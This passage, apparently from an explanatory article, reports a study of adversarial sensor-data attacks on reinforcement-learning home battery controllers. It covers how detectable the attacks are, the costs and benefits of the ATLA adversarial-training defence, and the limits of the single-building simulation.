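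Individual altered readings are still not easy to find, because 97.6 per cent of the hourly changes under attack were within the range of the clean ones. A defender with a year of data could tell that something was wrong but not which hours were false. A few false hours might be enough for an attacker who wants to cause one large peak.

A defender could also use knowledge of the task to detect the attack. The altered readings sometimes show sunlight at night, because the attack can add up to 28.6 W/m² of direct sunshine at any hour. The attack also alters the weather forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead, independently of how it alters the later measurements. This raised the average error of the temperature forecasts by 0.75 °C. A utility with a second source of weather data could check the readings against it immediately, instead of waiting to compare forecasts with measurements.

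### A smaller regret and a worse controller

To test a defence called ATLA, Broda-Milian trained another discrete PPO controller alongside a learned attacker, with the two taking turns to improve. The defended controller had a smaller regret than the ordinary one under every attack tested. Under the untargeted attacks, it still used more electricity than the ordinary controller, because it used more even without an attack.

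Against a stronger attack, the choice depends on how often the attack happens. The defended controller is better overall if

$$\text{share of time under attack} > \frac{\text{extra clean consumption}}{\text{reduction in regret}}$$

If the defence raises clean consumption by 0.05 and cuts the regret from 0.12 to 0.04, it is worthwhile only if the house is under attack more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Broda-Milian and colleagues advise against ATLA for an ordinary home, but think it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant or a very large battery, where an attack could affect the whole grid. The defended controller also had better daily peaks and ramping under attack, and it resisted the black-box attack well.

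In early attempts at the defence that allowed the learned attacker large perturbations, the controller learned never to use the battery. Its regret is zero and its consumption is 1, so by regret alone it would be the most robust controller in the study.

The defence made the changed actions less harmful but did not make them less frequent, so it would have appeared to do nothing if judged by success rate alone. ACG changed 99 per cent of each controller's actions, and the constrained attack changed 44.7 per cent of the defended controller's actions, compared with 39.0 per cent of the ordinary one's. An analysis of which readings mattered most found that the defended controller relied more on the time and less on the battery's charge and the household load. The learned attacker could not alter the time readings during training, so this protection might not hold against an attacker who can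 change the controller's clock.

### One house and one year

All these results come from one building. The attack software required a controller with a single output, so the controller could manage only one battery. A controller for several batteries might respond differently, because an error with one battery could cancel or add to an error with another.

The simulated weather and household demand are the same in every episode, which removes most of the chance variation that makes regret hard to measure in games and robotics. But the controllers were tested on the same year they were trained on. Their clean performance, and perhaps their response to false readings, could differ in a year with a colder winter or an electric car to charge. The study also compares only one trained controller of each type, so a difference between SAC and PPO may partly reflect chance in training.

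The simulated grid can supply any amount of power, and its prices do not respond to demand. The indicators therefore measure how an attack changes one house's use of the grid. Broda-Milian notes that a 5 per cent increase across many homes could contribute to cascading failures when the grid is already strained, but testing that would require a simulator that includes the grid and many houses attacked at once.
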